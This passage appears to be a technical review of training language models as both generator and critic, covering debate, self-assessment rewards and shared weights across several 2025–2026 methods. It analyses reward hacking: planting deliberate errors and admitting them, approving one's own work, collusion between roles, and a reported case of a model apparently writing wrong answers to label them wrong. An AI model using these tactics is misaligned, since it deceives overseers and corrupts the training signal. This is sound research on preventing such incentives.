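The most useful measurement would be how often the judge upholds true objections and how often it upholds false ones, tracked separately throughout training. If the rate for false objections stays well below the rate for true ones, a dishonest critic mainly slows the generator's improvement. If the two rates approach each other, developers should stop training before accuracy collapses.

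Kenton and colleagues combine the judge's errors into a single number, the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). It is 1 when the judge's verdicts always match the truth and 0 when they are unrelated to it. If $g$ is the share of answers that are sound, it equals

$$\text{MCC} = \sqrt{g(1-g)}\; \frac{\Delta}{\sigma}$$

This is the learning signal from *Rate or Fate?* multiplied by a factor that depends only on $g$. In the example, the MCC is 0.93 with the honest critic and 0.65 with the critic that always objects. The MCC fell steadily in the baseline and stayed stable for much longer under debate, which supports the view that Bob kept the signal useful.

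However, the MCC can change even when the judge's error rates don't. If the share of sound answers rose from 70% to 90%, the MCC for the critic that always objects would fall from 0.65 to 0.47 with the same uphold rates. Accuracy changed much less than that in the DeepMind runs, so the effect there was probably small. An average can also hide the subtle flaws in the last example, so developers would need separate rates for different kinds of flaw, measured with several word limits.

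Testing successive versions of Bob on a fixed set of sound and flawed answers would show whether its false objections were becoming more convincing. If the answers weren't fixed, changes in Alice's answers could mask changes in Bob. The researchers did test versions of Alice and Bob from slightly different points in training against each other. Both seemed to stop improving after about 40% of the training, with no clear sign that they were cycling through the same strategies.

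People who want to use the critiques later need another test, in which the judge rules on the same answers with and without them. The critiques are useful if they help the judge reject more flawed answers without rejecting many more sound ones. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), cited by Kenton and colleagues, found that debate without training helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

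Bob may not lack that ability. It learned to classify fixed solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when the researchers rewarded it for doing so correctly. Progress was slow when they instead rewarded it for bringing the judge to the right verdict, perhaps because the judge's votes were too noisy or because the judge rarely changed its verdict. Developers who want a critic for later use could therefore train a separate one with an accuracy reward and check its reasons by meta-verification.

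The choice between the two aims is less clear if developers want to use the debaters again. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest that developers could sometimes run the full debate after training to catch undesirable behaviour by Alice. The judge would then rely on Bob's objections, and any false objection it upheld could block a good answer.

All these measurements depend on knowing which answers are sound. For open-ended research or questions of taste, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest replacing the answer key with a more powerful judge that is kept out of training. Any bias this judge shares with the training judge would affect both the rewards and the measurements, so a critic that learned to exploit that bias could still appear to be helping.

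## When one model plays both roles

In the DeepMind experiment, Alice and Bob were the same Gemini model with different instructions. The third disputed question is whether sharing weights helps both roles or lets them collude.

Supporters point out that one network takes less memory than two, and that whatever it learns in one role is available in the other. *SPIRAL* (2025), which trains a single model to play both sides of competitive language games, adds that each side always faces an opponent improving as fast as it is. However, a critic that shares the generator's misconceptions will tend to approve the answers they produce. A model that collects reward in both roles might also use one role to make the other easier. Bob showed no sign of this and rarely conceded by the end of training, but Bob's reward was whatever Alice lost, so Bob gained nothing by helping Alice.

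### Rewards that cancel out

The simplest way to train one model in two roles is to add up all the reward from an exchange and train on the total. The model learns nothing this way if the two roles have opposed rewards. If the generator earns $r$ and the critic earns $1 - r$, every exchange totals 1 whoever wins, so every advantage is zero.

*Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) proves a similar result for zero-sum games in which one output serves both players. Output $z_i$ earns $r_i$ when the trainer scores it for the first player and $-r_i$ when the trainer scores it for the second. If both scores go into one comparison group, the group's average is exactly zero, and the two pushes on the weights are

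$$\frac{r_i}{\sigma}\,\nabla \log \pi(z_i) \;+\; \frac{-r_i}{\sigma}\,\nabla \log \pi(z_i) = 0$$

The two roles' rewards cancel for every output, not only on average. The proof doesn't apply when the generator and critic write different texts and the trainer credits each text with its own role's reward.

Even when each role has its own reward, the trainer must still decide what to compare that reward with, such as the average over both roles or the average for that role alone. If a win earns 1, a loss earns 0 and the critic wins 80% of exchanges, the average over both roles is 0.5, but the generator's average is 0.2 and the critic's is 0.8.

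| Outcome for the role | Reward minus the common average | Reward minus the role's own average |
|---|---|---|
| Generator wins | +0.5 | +0.8 |
| Generator loses | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| Critic wins | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Critic loses | −0.5 | −0.8 |

When both roles share one baseline, an estimate of the average reward, training reinforces every routine win by the critic as strongly as a rare win by the generator. *SPIRAL* therefore keeps a separate baseline for each role. *Breaking the Impasse* (2026), which trains models for social games, argues that a shared baseline biases the updates. But a fixed offset averages out over many samples, as the first answer's mark did for Xi and colleagues, so the main harm is extra noise.

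### Paying both roles from a common pot

Adding together rewards that aren't opposed creates a different problem, because the model can earn more by answering wrongly on purpose. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a correct verdict on it earns 0.7, and the model trains on the sum. On a hard question, it has a 10% chance of answering correctly and a 75% chance of judging its answer correctly, so an honest attempt earns an average of $0.1 + 0.7 \times 0.75 = 0.625$. If the model instead writes an obviously wrong answer and marks it wrong, it earns 0.7. In general, if its verdicts on honest attempts are right with probability $v$, failing on purpose earns a higher reward whenever the chance of a correct answer is below $0.7(1-v)$.

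A model could also increase its reward by approving its own work. If the critic's verdict sets the generator's reward and nobody checks the verdict, a bad answer that the critic approves gets as much reward as a good one.

A model that plays both roles may earn more total reward by writing bad answers that are easy to judge. Training is less likely to find this strategy when each text earns only its own reward, because no update then directly rewards a bad answer for the easy verdict that followed it. A single reward covering both the answer and the verdict directly encourages the strategy.

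### A proof and an assessment of it

DeepSeekMath-V2's generator has a reward of this second kind. It writes a proof, then a self-assessment that lists the proof's problems and scores it 0, 0.5 or 1. Shao and colleagues added the self-assessment after noticing that a generator asked to write and analyse a proof in one go tended to call it correct, even when the separately trained critic easily found flaws. The generator could improve a proof with outside feedback, but it didn't examine its own work as strictly as the critic did. In their procedure the generator starts as a copy of the trained critic, so learning to judge proofs was apparently not enough to make it judge its own strictly.

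If the critic gives the proof a score of $s$ and the generator gives it $s'$, the reward is

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \cdot \left( 0.76\, s + 0.24\, (1 - |s' - s|)\, R_{\text{meta}} \right)$$

where $R_{\text{meta}}$ is the meta-verification rating of the self-assessment. The table assumes the right layout and full marks for the reasons given:

| Score the proof deserves | Score the generator claims | Reward |
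|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

Admitting failure earns 0.24 more reward than falsely claiming success, and solving the problem earns another 0.76. The generator can't raise its reward by approving its own work, because the critic supplies both $s$ and $R_{\text{meta}}$. The generator's instructions also encourage honesty. They state that the worst possible response is a wrong solution presented as correct, and that it is fine to report a flaw the generator can't fix.

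A larger second weight would make failure more attractive. Suppose the generator can't tell whether its proof is right, and would name the real flaw in a wrong proof only half the time. It could claim success, call the proof a failure, or plant an obvious error and admit it. These are the average rewards if every proof is either fully correct or worthless and the two weights add up to 1:

| Chance that an honest attempt succeeds | Strategy | Second weight 0.24 | Second weight 0.50 |
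|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Try, and claim success | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10% | Try, and call it a failure | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 10% | Plant an error and admit it | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 40% | Try, and claim success | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 40% | Try, and call it a failure | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| 40% | Plant an error and admit it | 0.24 | 0.50 |

With the actual weights, planting an error earns more than an honest attempt only on problems the generator rarely solves. With equal weights, it would also earn more on problems the generator solves 40% of the time. Better self-assessment reduces the incentive to plant errors. Under the actual weights, a generator that always found its real flaw would earn 0.29 for an honest attempt at the harder problem, more than the planted error earns.

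Comparing outputs within a group weakens the protection from the small weight on self-assessment. Suppose four proofs of one problem all fail and only one self-assessment reports the failure. The rewards are 0.24, 0, 0 and 0, and that output's advantage is +1.73. Any other positive weight would give the same advantage, because the standard deviation scales with the reward. The weight matters when some proofs succeed. If one of the four is correct and the generator rates it correct, the failed proof with the accurate self-assessment has an advantage of −0.17 with the actual weights and +0.30 with equal ones. Equal weights would therefore reinforce a failed proof even though the group contains a correct one.

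All this follows from the formula. Shao and colleagues don't compare different weights, and they report no planted errors. But they found that the finished generator usually identifies the genuine problems in proofs it can't complete. They also had the generator write 32 proofs for each of 31 problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad shortlist and pick the best by its own scores. DeepSeek's critic rated the chosen proofs much higher than the average proof.

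One model, the final generator, wrote and checked every proof in the contest search. Mathematicians marked the best proofs and gave them 118 out of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition. So a single model can perform both roles well, at least when the critic that trained it was a separate model. But the two weren't completely separate, because from the second round of training, the new critic started from a model that combined the previous round's proving and checking abilities. It could therefore have inherited blind spots from the generator.

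### Learning to do without the critique

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ICRL*, published in May, train both roles at once on one set of weights. Their aim is to make the generator succeed without a critique on tasks where it first needed one. One round works like this:

1. The generator attempts a task, and the environment reports whether it succeeded.
2. If it failed, the critic reads the attempt and writes a critique.
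3. The generator tries again with the critique in its prompt.
4. The critic earns 1 if the second attempt succeeds. If not, it earns the change in the generator's score, which is zero on tasks that are simply passed or failed.
5. The trainer takes the critique out of the prompt and trains the generator on the second attempt as if it had written it unaided.

If one model plays both roles and is trained on their combined reward, it would do best by failing its first attempt. A task solved at the first attempt produces a total reward of 1. If the first attempt fails and the second succeeds, the generator receives 0 and then 1, and the critic receives 1, for a total of 2. ICRL avoids this problem by crediting each text with its own reward, so the failed attempt receives 0 whatever happens next. It also compares generator outputs only with other generator outputs for the same task, and critiques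 only with other critiques.

The fifth step needs a correction, because some of what the generator writes after reading a critique makes sense only as a response to it. Each token $y_t$ (a word or part of a word) in the second attempt therefore has a weight

$$w_t = \frac{\pi(y_t \mid q, y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t \mid q, c, y_{<t})}$$

where $q$ is the task, $c$ is the critique and $y_{<t}$ is the text so far. If a token had a 40% probability with the critique and 30% without it, its weight is 0.75, and the generator learns from it almost fully. If the probability without the critique was only 2%, the weight is 0.05. Lin and colleagues cap large weights to keep training stable. On ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, the average weight started below 1 and rose steadily, which suggests that the generator was absorbing the advice.

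They compared ICRL with GRPO, the group comparison from *DeepSeekMath* applied to the generator alone, and with Critique-GRPO, which also learns from critiques but doesn't train the critic. The agent tasks are household chores, online shopping and questions that require several searches. The figures are average scores for Qwen3 models:

| Training | Agent tasks, 4 billion parameters | Agent tasks, 8 billion parameters | Maths, 8 billion parameters |
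|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 49.2 | 52.8 | 68.3 |
| Critique-GRPO | 55.9 | 56.6 | 73.3 |
| ICRL | 57.0 | 57.8 | 75.3 |

ICRL beat GRPO by an average of 6.4 points on agent tasks and 7.0 on maths. Most of that gain came from learning from critiques, since Critique-GRPO, which does this without training the critic, was only 1 to 2 points behind ICRL. Training the critic can account for at most that remaining gap, and other differences between the two methods may explain part of it.

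The ICRL critic seems to give useful advice. One round of its critiques raised the success rate of a fixed, trained 8-billion-parameter generator on ALFWorld from 90.5% to 95.0%. Critiques from a 20-billion-parameter model also raised it to 95.0%, and those from a 32-billion-parameter model raised it to 94.5%. The ICRL critic used only 57 tokens on average, compared with 922 for the 20-billion-parameter model and 527 for the 32-billion-parameter model. The comparison didn't include an untrained 8-billion-parameter critic, so it's unclear how much of the ICRL critic's skill came from training.

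Lin and colleagues also tested the separate comparison groups by putting both roles' rewards into one group, which lowered the average over all tasks from 69.8 to 68.4. Removing the token weights lowered it to 67.8. Scores fell on every type of task in both tests, but the differences were small. The results support using a separate baseline for each role, but they don't show whether sharing a network helps, because the roles shared one in both tests.

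ICRL's critic reads only attempts that the environment has already marked as failures, so it can't learn to fault sound answers or to recognise them. A user would need another way to know when to ask for a critique.

### Training on answers and verdicts together

A critic that has to tell sound answers from flawed ones is a better test of whether one skill helps the other. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout*, from February 2026, trains one model to both answer and criticise, using ordinary maths problems. The model writes several answers to a question (the first-order rollout), then several critiques of a chosen answer (the second-order rollout). A correct answer earns a reward of 1, and a correct verdict earns 0.7. For each question, the researchers keep one correct and one incorrect answer for the critic, and they discard questions whose answers are all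 right or all wrong.

They compared training on both skills with training on each alone. The table gives the averages over five sets of maths problems for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model:

| Reinforcement learning on | Answers correct | Verdicts correct |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.6% | – |
| Verdicts only | 48.3% | 73.8% |
| Answers only | 56.7% | – |
| Both | 59.3% | 78.6% |

Training on verdicts alone improved the model's answers by almost 7 points, so some skill transfers from criticising to answering. Training on both answers and verdicts gave the best results in both roles, for this model and the other four tested. The joint method generates more text per question and converges more slowly, so part of its advantage comes from extra computation.

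Giving the critic a balanced mix of right and wrong answers contributed to the gain. When the researchers picked its answers at random, most were wrong, and the joint method's scores dropped to 57.3% for answers and 74.9% for verdicts. In another test, a reward of 0.8 for a correct rejection and 0.6 for a correct approval made the critic approve fewer answers, though a larger share of its approvals were right. The researchers didn't vary the weighting between answer and verdict rewards, so the effect of choosing 0.7 is unknown.

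Unlike ICRL, this method puts answers and critiques into one comparison group. Early in training, only about 10% of answers were correct. If half the verdicts were right, the average reward would have been 0.1 for an answer and 0.35 for a critique, so answers would typically have scored below the group's average and critiques above it. The method still worked, which fits the view that a shared baseline mostly adds noise. ICRL's 1.4 points are the only measurement here of that noise's effect.

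In the same paper, the researchers came closest to observing one role serve the other. When they rewarded only verdicts and let the model judge its own fresh answers, it performed much worse than when it judged a fixed set of answers prepared in advance. They suggest that the model had found a shortcut by deliberately writing wrong answers and then labelling them all wrong.

The researchers observed the fall in performance, but deliberate failure is their interpretation, and they write only that the model "seems" to do this. The answers earned no reward in these runs, so no update directly encouraged wrong ones. A feedback loop could have produced the same result if updates that favoured the verdict "wrong" damaged the model's answers as a side effect, making that verdict correct more often. If the researchers were still balancing right and wrong answers, labelling everything wrong would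 have been correct only half the time.

Rewarding the model for its answers as well as its criticism removed the problem of deliberate failure. The model then did better with fresh answers than with fixed ones. When the generator is rewarded for correctness, using an answer key that neither role controls, it loses reward by failing deliberately.

### Player and referee

Open-ended instructions have no answer key, and there the model's own judgement may have to supply the reward. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *URPO*, do this with a model that acts as both player and referee. The referee gives scores without written objections, so it does only part of a critic's job. The model learns from three kinds of data:

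- On maths and programming problems, an automatic check sets the player's reward.
- On answers that people or other models have already ranked, the referee scores each answer and earns a reward for putting them in the right order.
- On open-ended instructions, the player writes eight answers, the referee scores them together, and those scores become the player's rewards.

The reward for the ranked answers is Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Three answers form three pairs, so a perfect ranking earns 1 and a ranking with one pair reversed earns 1/3.

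An equal bonus for all eight answers has no effect under group comparison, even if the referee scores its own answers highly, as might be expected. The model also earns no reward for scoring answers to open-ended instructions, because the referee's reward comes only from the ranked data. The remaining danger is that the referee consistently prefers some feature that doesn't make answers better, and the player learns to produce more of it.

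Lu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model in this way and compared it with one whose rewards for open-ended instructions came from a separate, fixed referee. The shared model scored higher on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction-following judged by GPT-4o (44.8 against 42.2), and had a higher maths average (35.7 against 32.7). But the shared model learned directly from the ranked answers, while in the comparison only the referee did, so the improvement may come from the extra data and not from combining the two roles in one network. With a Qwen3 model, the shared version still led on AlpacaEval, but the maths averages were almost equal.

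The player learned from the self-assigned scores. When trained without the open-ended instructions, the same model scored 31.4 on AlpacaEval, down from 41.6 before training.

The referee needed outside data to improve substantially. On RewardBench, which tests whether a model prefers the better of two answers, it scored 57.2 before any training and 62.4 when Lu and colleagues left out the ranked answers. With ranked answers and reasoning problems it scored 85.2, compared with 83.6 for the separate referee. The version that reached 85.2 never scored its own answers during training, so we can't tell from its score whether self-scoring makes a referee more lenient or less accurate.

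### A critic with nothing to lose

Peng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, published in March, divide one network into four roles. A challenger invents problems, a planner outlines a solution, a solver writes the answer, and a critic scores the problems and plans. Tests or reference answers decide whether the solver is right. The roles earn these rewards:

| Role | Reward |
|---|---|
| Challenger | Equal parts critic's score, difficulty for the solver, and correct format |
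| Planner | Half critic's score, half correct format |
| Solver | 0.6 for correctness, 0.2 for the critic's score of the plan, 0.2 for correct format |
| Critic | Correct format only |

Because the two roles' rewards have different averages and spreads, Peng and colleagues' SAGE normalises each role separately, using the average and standard deviation of that role's rewards over the whole batch. Easy and hard problems in a batch therefore share one average, so SAGE can credit a solver for being given an easy problem. ICRL also separates the roles, but it compares outputs only within one task.

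The critic receives no reward for accuracy, and its scores help determine the rewards for the three other roles, which share its weights. No update directly rewards leniency, and none discourages it. During training, a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on validation problems rose from 29.1% to a peak of 69.5%, then fell to 61.6% by step 240. The pool of problems the critic had approved grew faster from about step 120 and reached more than 20,000.

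A critic that had become too lenient would produce this pattern, as would a challenger that had become good at writing clear but repetitive problems. Peng and colleagues prefer an explanation closer to the second. Independently checking the critic's scores at different stages could distinguish between the two, but the paper reports only the pool's size and the model's accuracy.

SAGE brought modest gains when measured near its peak. The average over nine maths and programming tests rose from 40.4% to 42.0% for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 47.6% to 50.1% for the 7-billion-parameter model. A newer 4-billion-parameter model barely improved, from 55.7% to 55.9%. When the researchers stopped training the critic, the smallest model scored 40.4%, the same as before training. This result is weak evidence about the value of a good critic, because the critic's training covers only its format.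 The roles also share weights, so updates from the other three still change the critic's behaviour when its own reward is turned off.

### Shared and separate weights compared

Two papers compare shared and separate weights directly and reach opposite results. *IterSynth* (2026) trains a research agent in which a planner decides what to look for and a synthesiser combines the findings. A single 8-billion-parameter model that played both roles scored 3.5 points higher on average than two separate models of the same size, even though the pair had twice as many weights. *IterSynth* attributes this to each separate model seeing only the training examples for its own role.

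That result supports the idea that skills transfer between roles. But both versions learned by imitating examples, so neither role had a reward that the other could help it earn. A planner and a synthesiser also work towards the same result, whereas a critic is supposed to find fault with the generator.

*Beyond Reward Scoring* (October 2026) is closer to self-critique training. Its generator learns to produce responses that involve more than text, and its critic learns to judge them. Their weights normally update separately. In one comparison, a single model played both roles with different prompts. It improved in both, but its responses improved less than those of the separately trained generator.

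Writing a critique also didn't improve the shared critic's judgement. Over the later part of training, its first judgement of which response was better was right 66.0% of the time, and its final judgement 62.9%. In the generator role, the same model was right 63.7% of the time. A judgement counted as right only if it favoured the better response whichever one came first. These figures come from the training data and the gaps between them varied from one period to another, so they are weak evidence of how the critic would do on new material. They are consistent with a critic that has failed to specialise, and don't suggest that it was approving responses for the generator's benefit.
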